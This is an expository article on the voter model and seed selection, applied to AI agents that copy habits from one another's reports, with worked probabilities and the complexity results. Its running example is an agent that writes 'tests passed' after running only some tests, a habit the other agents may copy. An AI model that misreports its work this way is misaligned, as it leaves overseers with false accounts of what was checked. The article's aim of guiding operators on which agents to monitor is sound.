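# Seed Selection in the Voter Model and the Spread of a Behavioural Quirk Among AI Agents That Copy One Another

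## The voter model, seed selection and AI agents that copy

The voter model is a mathematical model of imitation. Each member of a network has one of two behaviours and occasionally copies the behaviour of a randomly chosen neighbour. Seed selection is the problem of choosing which few members should start with a behaviour so that it spreads as far as possible. Probability theorists and physicists have studied the voter model for half a century, and computer scientists began studying seed selection around 2001 for use in advertising. Both are relevant to a newer situation, in which many AI agents work side by side and read what the others write.

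Suppose ten agents maintain a piece of software in a shared workspace. Each agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools, a memory and messages from other agents. When an agent finishes a task, it leaves a short report in a common folder. One agent begins to write "tests passed" after running only the tests for the file it changed, though it used to run all of them and nothing in its instructions asks for the change. The other nine read its reports before starting their own work, so they now have the shortcut as an example of how to do the job. A distinctive habit like this, which the task does not require, is a quirk. Other examples are a pet phrase or an odd way of laying out a table. The person in charge of the deployment wants to know whether the other nine will copy the shortcut.

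### How an update works

The voter model reduces the matter to three operations, which repeat indefinitely:

1. Pick one agent at random, with the same chance for each.
2. Pick one of its neighbours at random, that is, one of the agents whose output it reads.
3. Let the first agent take over whatever the second is doing at that moment, quirk or no quirk.

Copying can remove the shortcut as well as spread it. If an agent with the shortcut happens to copy an agent without it, the first agent goes back to running all the tests.

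In the workspace, where everyone reads everyone, the first update passes the shortcut on with probability 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10, because one of the nine agents without it must be chosen to update and must then pick the one agent with it from its nine neighbours. The same update wipes the shortcut out with probability 1/10, because the agent that has it may be chosen, and all its neighbours lack it. With probability 8/10, nothing changes. Later, when m agents show the shortcut, that number is equally likely to rise or fall by one, each with probability m(10 − m)/90. The probability that a behaviour ends up everywhere, called the fixation probability, therefore equals the share of members who start with it, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opinion dynamics*. For one agent in ten, it is 1/10.

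The even balance assumes that agents have no preference between the two behaviours. *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process* (Durocher, Karras and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general rule in which a neighbour with the quirk counts r times in the draw, where r is the bias, and a neighbour without it counts once. An agent with three neighbours, one of which has the shortcut, copies the shortcut with probability r/(r + 2), which is one third at r = 1 and one half at r = 2. The bias may well be above 1 for a shortcut that saves effort and below 1 for one that looks careless.

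### Why it ends with everyone or no one

If all ten agents use the shortcut, or none do, each agent can only copy what it already does, so no later update can change anything. Mathematicians call these absorbing states because the process can enter them but cannot leave.

On a connected network, every mixed situation can still reach one of these two. As long as some agents have the quirk and others lack it, at least one agent without it must read an agent with it, since otherwise no chain of reading would lead from one group to the other. With ten agents and no bias, the probability that this agent updates next and copies that neighbour is at least 1/10 × 1/9, or one in ninety. At most nine such updates in a row would give every agent the quirk. Such a run is extremely unlikely at any given moment, but its probability is always above some fixed positive number, and the process gets a fresh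 attempt every nine updates, so the probability of staying mixed for ever is zero. In practice the process usually ends much sooner, through a less orderly sequence of updates.

The argument depends on conditions that a real deployment may not meet. The network must be connected. Because reading has a direction, this means that a chain of reading must lead from every agent to every other, which Durocher and colleagues assume throughout. An agent that reads nobody breaks the chain and never changes its behaviour. The network must also be finite. Starnini and colleagues note that the two behaviours coexist indefinitely on an infinite grid of three or more dimensions.

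The outcome also depends on when agents update. Some agent systems run in rounds, with every agent acting at once. If two agents read only each other and just one has the shortcut, they swap when they copy at the same instant, and they keep swapping forever. For simultaneous updates, Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, therefore state the result only for connected networks that are not bipartite. A bipartite network splits into two groups with every link running between them, such as writers and reviewers who never read members of their own group.

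The process may take a long time to end. For simultaneous updates, Shirzadi and colleagues report an upper bound on the expected time that grows with the cube of the number of agents. If all agents are neighbours and update one at a time, the average time grows only in proportion to their number, where one unit of time gives each agent about one update. A deployment that its operators wipe and restart every evening may never reach the point where all or none of the agents have the quirk. For such a system, the number of agents with the quirk just before each wipe is more informative than the final state.

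### Who copies whom

The order of the first two operations determines which agents have more influence when some agents have more neighbours than others. It makes no difference when all agents have the same number. Take one orchestrator, an agent that hands out work, and nine workers. The workers read only the orchestrator, and the orchestrator reads all nine. If only the orchestrator has the quirk, then under the rule above, which picks the copier first, the next update passes the quirk to a worker with probability 9/10 and removes it from the orchestrator with probability 1/10.

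In the reverse order, a randomly chosen sender imposes its behaviour on a random neighbour. Nine times out of ten the sender is a worker, whose only neighbour is the orchestrator, so the orchestrator takes on the worker's behaviour and the quirk is gone. Starnini and colleagues distinguish these two versions and a third, which picks a link first, and stress that they produce different dynamics. The copier-first version naturally suits agents that consult the work of others when they begin a task. The sender-first version may be closer to a system in which agents send one another instructions.

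With the copier-first rule in place, the terms of the model translate into a deployment as follows.

| In the model | In a deployment |
|---|---|
| Node | An agent |
| Link | "Reads the output of" |
| Copying | Taking over a habit seen in context, that is, in the text the agent has before it as it works |
| Seed | An agent in which the habit first appears |
| Budget (k) | The number of such agents |

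The row on copying matters most and is the least certain. It is not obvious that a language model that has read nine reports picks one at random and imitates it, and whether it behaves as if it did has to be measured.

### Origins of the two problems

Clifford and Sudbury proposed the copying process in 1973 as a model of two species competing for territory. Holley and Liggett (1975) developed it independently in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, as Jung (2003) records in *The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process*. Holley and Liggett's main tool was a duality, a way of studying one random process by means of another. For the voter model, this means tracing each agent's present behaviour back to the neighbour it came from, then to the neighbour that one copied, and so on to the start. Each trail moves at random through the network, and two trails that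 meet stay together from then on. Once all the trails have merged, every agent's behaviour descends from a single agent at the start. In the workspace, a shortcut that all ten agents share would then descend from one agent, even if three agents had found it separately.

Seed selection came out of marketing. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (2001), Domingos and Richardson argued that companies judged customers only by their own purchases and ignored their "network value", the profit from sales to other people they influence. Their example was the email service Hotmail, which put an advertisement for itself in every message its users sent and grew from nothing to 12 million users in 18 months. Finding the best set of customers would require trying every combination, which is impractical for a large market, so they proposed several shortcuts. None of the shortcuts guaranteed how close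 its result would be to the best set.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, supplied that assurance. They gave the problem the form that most later work uses: for a budget of k seeds, find the k members that lead to the largest expected number of adopters. This is influence maximisation. They studied it mainly in two models of spread:

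- In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets a single chance to win over each neighbour, with a given probability of success.
- In the linear threshold model, each member draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and adopts once the weighted share of adopters among its neighbours reaches that threshold.

In both models an adopter stays an adopter, which suits a decision like buying a telephone. In the voter model an agent can lose the quirk again. A single seed in a cascade always remains an adopter itself, but when the quirk starts with a single seed in the ten-agent workspace, it disappears nine times out of ten. For this reason Durocher and colleagues maximise the fixation probability, while Kempe and colleagues maximise the number of adopters.

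The better model for a deployment depends on where the quirk is stored. If an agent writes the quirk into an instruction file that nobody revises, a cascade probably fits better. If the quirk survives only through recent messages in the agent's context, newer messages can displace it, and the voter model is closer.

Kempe and colleagues also treated a case with reversion, in which each member draws a fresh threshold at every step and so may later drop the behaviour. With equal weights that add up to one, this is the voter model with simultaneous updates: if three of an agent's four neighbours show the behaviour, the agent shows it at the next step with probability three quarters. Kempe and colleagues added up the steps that all members spent showing the behaviour before a fixed deadline. They showed that choosing seeds to maximise this total becomes an ordinary cascade problem on a larger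 network, with one copy of each member for every step. For the system that its operators restart each evening, this total is arguably a better measure of exposure than the fixation probability.

### Hard to solve exactly, easy to solve fairly well

For both cascade models, Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best seed set is NP-hard and that a greedy algorithm achieves at least about 63% of the highest possible expected number of adopters. The algorithm adds one seed at a time, always choosing the one that raises the expected number most. The proof of the 63% bound uses the fact that this expected number is a submodular function of the seed set.

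A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Suppose a hundred agents each know some of the files in a large project. Deciding whether some ten of them together know every file is one puzzle in this class. Checking a given list of ten names is quick, but finding a list that works may mean going through about 17 trillion possible groups. Kempe and colleagues showed that a fast method for finding the best seeds in every cascade would also solve every puzzle of this kind fast. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, so it is no obstacle in a small system. With ten agents and a budget of three, there are 120 seed sets, and a computer can simulate them all.

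Submodularity means diminishing returns, in that a seed adds no more to a large seed set than to a smaller set inside it. Suppose that six agents read the output of three others, A, B and C, and always adopt what they read. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 read A; agents 1, 2 and 5 read B; agents 3, 4 and 6 read C. B wins three readers if it is the only seed, but only agent 5 if it is added after A, because A already has the other two. Cascades in general behave like this on average. Kempe and colleagues imagined that all the random successes and failures were settled in advance. Each seed then reaches a fixed set of members, and overlap between these sets gives diminishing returns.

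An approximation guarantee means that an algorithm's answer will reach at least a stated fraction of the best possible one on every instance. *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (Banerjee, Jenamani and Pratihar, 2018) presents algorithms with such guarantees as the usual recourse when a problem is NP-hard and an exact answer would take too long. With A, B and C and a budget of two, the greedy algorithm starts with A, which has four readers, then adds B or C to reach five. The best pair, B and C, reaches all six. Greedy therefore gets 83% of the best result here, and the theorem guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, on any cascade, less a small allowance because the expected number of adopters has to be estimated by simulation.

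Kempe and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. In the linear threshold model, its seeds produced about 18% more adopters than the physicists with the most links did, and over 40% more than those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The best-connected physicists tended to cluster together, so many of them reached the same people. In one setting of the independent cascade model, even random seeds did better than the best-connected ones when there were more than twelve seeds. A list of an organisation's busiest agents could likewise be a poor guide to which group would spread a quirk most widely.

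These theorems concern cascades and do not automatically apply to agents that can revert. Durocher and colleagues found that choosing the seeds that maximise the fixation probability in the voter model is easy without bias (r = 1) but NP-hard with bias in either direction. They also found that the greedy guarantee applies when the bias favours the quirk.

### Accidental seeds

A marketing department chooses its seeds, but in a deployment of AI agents the seeds are usually accidents, such as an ambiguous line in one agent's instructions, a tool error, or a web page that one agent read. The operator does not want the quirk to spread. Seed selection is still useful because the set of agents from which a quirk would spread furthest is also the set in which an unnoticed quirk would do the most harm. The operator can therefore use it to decide which agents to watch.

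The answer also depends on how often each agent picks up odd habits in the first place, which the marketing problem doesn't need to consider. With no bias, a quirk's chance of taking over is proportional to the number of neighbours of the agent it starts in. In the network of one orchestrator and nine workers, that chance is 1/2 for a quirk that starts in the orchestrator and 1/18 for one that starts in a given worker. If all ten agents are equally prone to stray habits, the orchestrator deserves nine times the attention of any one worker. But if one worker browses the open web all day and acquires such habits ten times as often as the orchestrator, that worker is the likelier source of a takeover, by ten to nine.

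## Choosing seeds when neither behaviour has an advantage

Without bias (r = 1), the best seeds can be found by counting links. The formula that gives the probabilities of 1/2 for the orchestrator and 1/18 for each of its nine workers also gives the best seed set for any budget. It applies when every agent that reads another is also read by it.

### Why degree decides

The number of agents with the quirk can drift on average. If only the orchestrator has the quirk, one update changes the number from 1 to an average of 9/10 × 2 = 1.8. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, weight each agent by its degree, the number of its neighbours, instead of counting all agents equally. The total degree of the agents with the quirk stays constant on average.

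To see why, take a network of n agents and a single link in it, between agent A, which has the quirk, and agent B, which lacks it. Two updates can change something along this link:

- B copies A. The update falls on B with probability 1/n, and B then picks A with probability 1/deg(B). The total degree of the agents with the quirk rises by deg(B), so the average gain is 1/n × 1/deg(B) × deg(B) = 1/n.
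- A copies B. By the same reasoning, the total falls by deg(A) with probability 1/n × 1/deg(A), so the average loss is also 1/n.

Gain and loss cancel on every link whose two agents differ, and the other links change nothing. The average total therefore stays where it began, right up to the end of the process. At the end, either nobody has the quirk and the total is zero, or everybody has it and the total is 2|E|, where |E| is the number of links and each link counts once for each of its two agents. If the quirk takes over with probability p, the average final total is p × 2|E|. Setting this equal to the total at the start gives

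p = (sum of the seeds' degrees) / 2|E|.

A lone seed v thus fixates with probability deg(v)/2|E|. The star of one orchestrator and nine workers has nine links, so 2|E| is 18. The orchestrator has degree 9 and each worker has degree 1.

The formula also shows that the probabilities of several seeds add up. The orchestrator and one worker together have a probability of 10/18, and two workers have 2/18. The best k seeds are therefore the k agents of highest degree, whether or not they are close together. Without bias, the voter model has none of the overlap that made the best-connected physicists less effective as seeds in Kempe and colleagues' cascades.

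The takeover probabilities of the n possible single seeds add up to one, so they average 1/n on every network. If each agent in a group of ten is equally likely to develop a new quirk, that quirk takes over with probability 1/10 however the operator arranges the links. Rearranging them can only make some agents' quirks more likely to take over and others' less likely.

The network's structure can, however, change how quickly the agents reach agreement. For networks in which the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, Sood and colleagues found that the average time until all agents agree grows in proportion to n × μ₁²/μ₂, where μ₁ is the average degree and μ₂ the average squared degree. Suppose that 90 of 100 agents have four neighbours and the other ten have forty. The factor μ₁²/μ₂ is then about a third, compared with one if all agents have the same degree, so the network with hubs reaches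 agreement roughly three times as fast on average.

### How many seeds make a takeover likely

Hassin and Peleg (2001), in *Distributed probabilistic polling and applications to proportionate agreement*, proposed the same random copying process as a simple way for computers in a network to agree on a value. They also asked how much influence a small set of members can have. Manohara and Zehmakan (2024), in *A Generalisation of Voter Model*, credit the degree formula to a 1999 version of this work.

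According to bounds summarised by Shirzadi and colleagues, a seed set whose size need not grow with the network is enough for a takeover probability of 1/2. For a probability of 1 − ε, with 1/n ≤ ε < 1/2, the smallest sufficient sets have a size of order √(n/ε).

These results describe the network that favours the quirk most. When every agent reads every other agent, half of them must start with the quirk for it to have a probability of 1/2 of spreading to all of them. In a star of any size, the quirk has the same probability when only the orchestrator starts with it.

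The jump just above 1/2 follows from the degree formula. A link between a seed and an outsider adds one to each side's degree total, so these links alone can never give the seeds more than half. The seeds also need links among themselves, and s seeds can have at most s(s − 1)/2 of those. Every outsider has at least one neighbour, so it adds at least one to the outsiders' total. The seeds do best if they all read one another and each outsider has only one link, to a seed.

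For a network of 100 agents, this arrangement gives the following ceilings on the takeover probability:

| Seeds | Highest possible probability of takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 25 | 90% |
| 62 | 99% |

An operator who finds a harmless-looking phrase in five of a hundred agents can therefore conclude, without knowing who reads whom, that it has at most a 55% chance of taking over. This limit applies when reading is mutual, all agents update equally often and none is biased towards either behaviour. It no longer holds if agents prefer the phrase.

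### When reading goes one way

In many deployments reading is not mutual. A reviewer may read a writer who never sees the reviews. Counting readers is then not enough, because it also matters how influential those readers are and how many other agents they read. Durocher and colleagues note that the probabilities still add up in this case and that the value for each lone seed comes from a system of n linear equations. For the unweighted voter model, the system is

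w(v) = sum of w(u)/(number of agents that u reads), over all agents u that read v,

together with the condition that all the weights w add up to one. Each agent divides its weight equally among the agents it reads, and w(v), the amount that v receives, is its fixation probability. If reading is mutual, the solution is deg(v)/2|E| again.

In a group made up of a planner, a writer and a reviewer, suppose the writer reads only the planner, the planner reads only the reviewer, and the reviewer reads both of the others. The solution is 2/5 for the planner, 2/5 for the reviewer and 1/5 for the writer. The reviewer and the writer have one reader each, so a count of readers would rank them equal. But a quirk that starts in the reviewer is twice as likely to take over as one that starts in the writer, because the planner reads only the reviewer, while the reviewer reads the planner as well as the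 writer.

A computer can easily solve the equations for thousands of agents. If the operator of a very large system knows only how many links each agent has, an approximation may be enough. *Conservation laws for voter-like models on directed networks* (2009) derives conserved quantities for large directed networks from the distribution of links and uses them to calculate the probability of each outcome.

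### Choosing seeds for a deadline

If a deployment restarts every evening, seeds should be ranked by their effect up to the restart. Even-Dar and Shapira (2007), in *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks*, solved the problem for any target time t by following each agent's behaviour backwards, as Holley and Liggett did. Agent u's behaviour after t rounds traces back to the agent where a random walk of t steps from u ends. The probability that u shows the quirk after t rounds is therefore the probability that this walk ends at a seed.

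Adding this up over all agents gives the expected number of adopters. It is a sum with one term for each seed:

expected adopters after t rounds = sum of g(v) over the seeds v,

where g(v) is the expected number of agents whose walks stop at v. To compute it, let M be the table whose entry in row u and column v is 1/deg(u) if u reads v, and zero otherwise. Multiply M by itself until it has the power t, and add up column v. (Adding up the rows gives 1 for every agent and no information.) Repeated squaring makes this fast, since ten squarings cover 1,024 rounds. If all seeds cost the same, the best set consists of the k agents with the largest g(v), and sorting a list finds it.

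Even-Dar and Shapira let all agents update at once but state that their results carry over to one update at a time. The only change is to the table: in each step, an agent now keeps its behaviour with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise copies as before. For the star, with one agent updating at a time, this gives:

| Updates so far | Expected adopters, quirk starts in the orchestrator | Expected adopters, quirk starts in one worker |
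|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.69 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 0.56 |
| Long run | 5 | 0.56 |

After one update, the value in the second column is the 1.8 from above. The value in the third is 1 + 1/90 − 1/10, or about 0.91, because a worker's quirk passes to the orchestrator with probability 1/10 × 1/9 and disappears with probability 1/10. The averages settle within about twenty updates, although single runs may stay mixed for longer. *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) describes the same two stages in general. The share of adopters quickly evens out between agents of high and low degree, and random fluctuations then continue until either every agent has the quirk or none does. The long-run average of five adopters comes from half the runs ending with ten and the other half with none.

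In the star, the orchestrator is the best seed at every deadline. Some other networks have one best seed for short deadlines and another for long ones. Suppose six agents all read one another, and one of them, the liaison, also exchanges reports with the lead of a separate team. The lead has three assistants who read nobody else. This makes ten agents and 19 links. The liaison has six neighbours, the other five agents in its group have five each, the lead has four and each assistant has one.

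In the long run, the lead is a worse seed than any of the six members of the large group. Its fixation probability is 4/38, compared with 6/38 for the liaison and 5/38 for the other five. After one update, however, the lead is the best seed, with 1.22 expected adopters compared with 1.03 for the liaison and just under 1 for the other five. The lead has this early advantage because its three assistants can copy no one else. The liaison overtakes the lead only after about 64 updates, and the rest of the large group does so after about 125. If the operators restart this system after 50 updates, the lead is still the best seed, but ranking agents by degree would select the liaison.

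Even-Dar and Shapira proved that, when all agents cost the same to seed, the highest-degree agents are the best choice once t reaches n⁵ rounds, or 100,000 rounds for ten agents. That bound covers even the slowest networks, and they note that the rule applies far sooner on networks where random walks spread quickly. They also showed that all agents very probably agree after about n³ log n rounds, so the seeds that maximise the expected number of adopters at that point also maximise the fixation probability.

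The same method works for the total time that agents spend showing the quirk before the restart. One adds up g(v) over all the rounds and sorts the agents by the result. Shirzadi and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues with an exact solution of this version.

Even-Dar and Shapira count each agent among its own neighbours, so an agent sometimes picks itself and stays as it is. This prevents the endless swapping that simultaneous updates can cause in a star. Manohara and Zehmakan interpret such a self-link as inertia. In the star, a worker now picks itself half the time and the orchestrator picks itself one time in ten. Their degrees rise to 2 and 10, and the fixation probabilities become 1/14 for a worker and 5/14 for the orchestrator. An agent that often repeats its own last report is harder to convert, so it has more influence than its number of neighbours alone would give it.

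### When some agents cost more than others

In marketing, a seed's cost is the price of persuading a customer. For an operator, the equivalent may be the time it takes to audit an agent. Suppose auditors have ten hours and want to cover as much takeover risk as possible. Auditing agent A covers 30% of the risk and takes six hours. Auditing agent B or C covers 20% and takes five hours each. Auditing A covers the most risk per hour, but the remaining four hours are too few to audit B or C. Auditing B and C instead takes all ten hours and covers 40%.

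This is the knapsack problem, in which one packs items of different values and weights into a bag of limited capacity so that the total value is as high as possible. It is NP-hard in general, but it is among the easiest NP-hard problems to approximate. Even-Dar and Shapira use a known method that comes as close to the best value as the user likes, say within 1% or 0.1%, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of agents and the precision.

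Their argument that an exact solution is out of reach in general needs a correction. They say the problem at time zero is the knapsack problem, but at time zero every seed counts for exactly one adopter, so buying the cheapest agents first is optimal. The problem does become hard when links have weights, because the agents' long-run values can then be any numbers, including those of a hard knapsack problem. If the links have no weights, the long-run values are proportional to the degrees, which are small whole numbers. A standard method then finds the exact best set in about n × 2|E| steps, at most a million for 100 agents, so an operator planning audits can treat the problem as solved.

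### Agents that have no habit yet

All these easy methods assume that every agent already has one of the two behaviours. Manohara and Zehmakan studied a version in which some agents have neither, and an agent that picks a neighbour without a behaviour stays as it is. They proved that choosing seeds to maximise the expected number of adopters at a given time is then NP-hard. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. A greedy algorithm guarantees that share.

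The additivity fails because seeds with shared readers now overlap, as they do in a cascade. For example, an agent might read three others, none of which ever changes. If one has the quirk and the other two have the ordinary behaviour, the agent shows the quirk a third of the time, and a second seed among the three raises this to two thirds. If the other two have no behaviour at all, picking them has no effect, so the agent is sure to adopt the quirk eventually, and a second seed among the three only makes this happen sooner.

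Whether a deployment falls under the easy or the hard case therefore depends on the quirk. If agents have always run all the tests, a colleague that stops doing so can return to the ordinary behaviour by copying them. If no agent has a layout for a new kind of report, agents that adopt the first one have no earlier layout to return to, and the operator should not rely on degree alone.

### When agents overwrite their neighbours

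The ranking changes in the sender-first version of the model, which population geneticists call the Moran process. *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2024) describes each update as a birth followed by a death, in which one agent reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Without bias, every agent is equally likely to reproduce. Durocher and colleagues point out that the copier-first voter model is also called the death-birth Moran process.

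The argument with a single link works here too, with different weights. Agent A overwrites B with probability 1/n × 1/deg(A), and B overwrites A with probability 1/n × 1/deg(B). If each agent is weighted by 1/degree, the average gain and the average loss are both 1/n × 1/deg(A) × 1/deg(B), so they cancel. The fixation probability of a lone seed is therefore proportional to 1/degree, and the best k seeds are the k agents with the fewest neighbours.

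In the star, the orchestrator has weight 1/9 and each worker has weight 1, so the weights add up to 82/9. A quirk takes over with probability 1/82 if it starts in the orchestrator and 9/82 if it starts in a given worker. The ranking is reversed, although the ten agents and nine links are the same.

Antal, Redner and Sood, in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, explain the reversal by what is likely to happen first. When agents copy, others will probably consult a well-connected agent before it consults anyone. When agents overwrite, one of that agent's many neighbours will probably overwrite it before it acts. For a worker, the odds are reversed. When agents overwrite, a worker with a quirk passes it to the orchestrator whenever the worker acts, with probability 1/10 per update, and loses it only if the orchestrator acts and chooses that worker, with probability 1/90.

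The reversal depends on agents overwriting one neighbour at a time, but orchestrators often send the same instruction to all their workers at once. If the orchestrator is equally likely at each step to copy from one worker's report or to send its own way of working to all nine, a quirk that it alone has will spread to everyone if the next event is a broadcast and disappear if it is a report. The chance that the quirk spreads to everyone is therefore again 1/2 if it starts in the orchestrator and 1/18 if it starts in any given worker.

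Suppose the orchestrator instead sends its instructions to one random worker at a time, and does so as often as it copies from a report. Influence along each link is then equal in both directions, and every agent has a probability of 1/10. Sood and colleagues find the same equality for their third rule, which picks a random link and has one of its two ends copy the other.

| What happens in the star | Orchestrator | Each worker |
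|---|---|---|
| The acting agent copies one neighbour | 1/2 | 1/18 |
| The acting agent overwrites one neighbour | 1/82 | 9/82 |
| The orchestrator copies one report or instructs one worker, equally often | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| The orchestrator copies one report or instructs all workers, equally often | 1/2 | 1/18 |

### Pull or push in a deployment

Anyone assessing a deployment therefore has to find out who decides when an agent takes in another's behaviour. Agents pull if they open a shared folder, search a common memory or look up an earlier report when they start a task. An agent with many neighbours then takes in behaviour no more often than one with few, because each looks things up on its own schedule. Agents push if they write into another agent's instructions or memory, or send messages that the recipient must process at once. An agent with many neighbours then changes more often, because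 more agents write to it.

Some designs look like push but work as pull, or the reverse. A message queue works as pull if the recipient takes one message at random at the start of each task and ignores the rest, even though it looks like push. A shared instruction file looks like something agents read at will, but it works as push if every agent must load it before each task, because whoever edits the file then broadcasts to all of them.

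Many systems combine the two, and then there is no need to put them in one class. It is enough to estimate from the logs how often each agent takes over behaviour from each other agent. Call q(u, v) the rate at which u takes over what v is doing, no matter which of them starts the exchange. The weights then follow from one equation for each agent v:

w(v) × (total rate at which v takes over behaviour from others) = sum of w(u) × q(u, v), over all other agents u.

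As before, the weights add up to one, and each agent's weight is its fixation probability as the only seed. All four rows of the table are solutions of this system. The system also covers agents that work at different speeds. In the copying version of the star, an orchestrator that acts twice as often as each worker has a fixation probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2, because it has twice as many chances to lose the quirk.

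The logs show messages and file accesses, but the rates in the equations measure how often an agent adopts another's behaviour. Estimating the rates from the logs assumes that every agent is equally likely to imitate what it reads, which only an experiment can establish. Until then, an operator can solve the equations for several plausible sets of rates and see which agents rank near the top each time.

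## Why choosing seeds becomes NP-hard when one behaviour is favoured

Ranking agents by degree finds the best seeds only if agents are indifferent between the two behaviours. Once they prefer one, the links among the seeds matter too, and no known algorithm finds the best set quickly on every network.

In the biased version of the voter model, suppose an updating agent has a neighbours with the quirk and b neighbours without it. According to Durocher and colleagues, it takes over the quirk with probability

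ra/(ra + b),

where r is the bias. If the agent reads one colleague more often than another, a and b become sums of weights instead of counts. If all the neighbours have the quirk, b is zero and the agent copies the quirk whatever r is. The bias therefore affects only agents that see both behaviours, and this explains most of what follows.

### What the bias could stand for

Among AI agents, the bias could favour a habit that looks helpful to the model reading it, such as adding a tidy summary table, or work against one that training discourages, such as reporting tests that the agent never ran.

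Language models do seem to have leanings of this kind. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) studied discussions between pairs of models and separated the other speaker's influence from the model's own leaning on the topic. For most models, it found that the leaning was stronger and largely matched the opinion the model gave when asked alone. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted standard models of opinion change to networks of language models. Most of the improvement in fit came from a term that draws every agent towards the same opinion. For health misinformation, the paper suggests alignment training as a plausible cause of this pull.

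A single number r captures only part of such a leaning. A language model may adopt a behaviour that none of its neighbours shows, or fail to adopt one that all of them show, and the voter model allows neither.

The star of one orchestrator and nine workers is small enough to calculate exactly. For a quirk that starts in a single agent, the takeover probabilities are:

| Bias r | Starts in the orchestrator | Starts in one worker |
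|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 11.7% |
| Very large | 90% | 50% |

A quirk that starts in the orchestrator takes over more than a third of the time, even if agents give it half the weight of the ordinary behaviour (r = 0.5). The workers read only the orchestrator, so they copy whatever it does when they update. With r near 0, the quirk still spreads to everyone if all nine workers update before the orchestrator does, which has a probability of 1/10.

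### A favoured quirk does best from neighbouring seeds

To isolate the effect of the bias, Durocher and colleagues look at regular networks, in which every agent has the same degree d. Without bias, every set of k seeds then has the same takeover probability, k/n. If r is slightly above 1, say 1 + ε, the probability becomes approximately k/n + ε × c, where

c = k(n − k)/2n − a(S)/2dn

and a(S) is the number of links between a seed and a non-seed. The first term is the same for all sets of k seeds. The best seeds are therefore those with the fewest links to outsiders, which means that they sit together.

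In a ring of six agents where each reads the two beside it and three are seeds, the first term of c is 9/12, or 3/4. If the seeds are in a row, two links join a seed to an outsider, so c = 3/4 − 2/24 = 2/3. If every other agent is a seed, all six links join a seed to an outsider, so c = 3/4 − 6/24 = 1/2. At r = 1.1, the formula gives takeover probabilities of about 56.7% for seeds in a row and 55% for alternating seeds. The exact values are 56.3% and 54.7%.

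The bias helps the quirk only when an updating agent has neighbours of both kinds. If a of its d neighbours have the quirk and b do not, a small bias ε raises its chance of taking the quirk by about ε × ab/d². The product ab is the number of pairs of neighbours that behave differently, so the quirk gains more when there are more such pairs. In the alternating ring, each agent's two neighbours behave the same way, so the bias has no effect on the first update. With three seeds in a row, four of the six agents have one neighbour with the quirk and one without.

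Durocher and colleagues derive the formula by writing one equation for each pair of agents, for how long the two are expected to disagree. Adding up all the equations shows that the total time linked agents disagree depends only on n, d and k. Adding up only the equations for linked pairs then gives the disagreement among agents with a common reader, where only the term a(S) depends on where the seeds are.

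For a budget of half the agents, finding the seeds with the fewest outside links means splitting the network into two halves with as few links as possible between them. This is the minimum bisection problem, which is NP-hard even if every agent has only three neighbours. A fast algorithm for finding the best seeds would solve it. Given the network, a budget of n/2 and a bias so close to 1 that the terms left out of the approximation cannot change the ranking, the algorithm would return one of the two halves as the seeds.

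In the cases this proof covers, the choice of seeds makes very little difference to the takeover probability. With half the agents as seeds, a(S) lies between 0 and dn/2, so the probabilities for the best and worst sets differ by at most about ε/4. At r = 1.01 that is a quarter of a percentage point, on a takeover probability of about 50%. If agents have clearly different degrees, a bias this weak only breaks ties, and an operator can still rank them by degree.

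At the other extreme, when r is very large, the problem becomes easy again. If two seeds read each other, each has a neighbour with the quirk whenever it updates, so it almost certainly keeps the quirk. Any linked pair will then almost certainly take over the network, as Durocher and colleagues illustrate with seven agents. A lone seed can still lose the quirk by updating before any of its neighbours does. If reading is mutual, its takeover probability approaches deg/(deg + 1), which gives the 90% and 50% for the star in the last row of the table. An operator who finds a very attractive habit in two agents that read each other can expect it to spread, wherever those two are in the network.

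### A disfavoured quirk needs a seed on every link

The formula for c also holds just below r = 1, where ε is negative. The best seeds are then those with the most links to outsiders, so the ranking on the ring reverses:

| Bias r | Three seeds in a row | Every other agent a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 13.9% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 77.8% |
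| Very large | 100% | 93.3% |

A disfavoured quirk becomes less common wherever agents can compare the two behaviours, so it spreads best if the ordinary agents see only the quirk.

Durocher and colleagues prove that when r is near 0, the quirk can take over only if the seeds form a vertex cover, a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link. Seeding every other agent on the ring meets this condition. Each of the three ordinary agents then reads only seeds, so it takes the quirk if it updates before they change. The chance that the next update falls on one of these three is 1/2. Two ordinary agents then remain, along with three agents that have the quirk but would lose it if they updated, so the chance that an ordinary agent takes the quirk next is 2/5. For the last ordinary agent, the chance is 1/3. Multiplying these gives the quirk a 1/15 chance of taking over, or 6.7%.

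Three seeds in a row leave at least one link without a seed. The two agents on that link read each other, so whenever one of them updates, it sees the ordinary behaviour and almost certainly copies it. Every other agent can return to the ordinary behaviour through a chain of updates that starts from this pair. Such a chain may be unlikely at any given moment, but as r approaches 0 it becomes far more likely than the pair ever adopting the quirk, so the quirk dies out.

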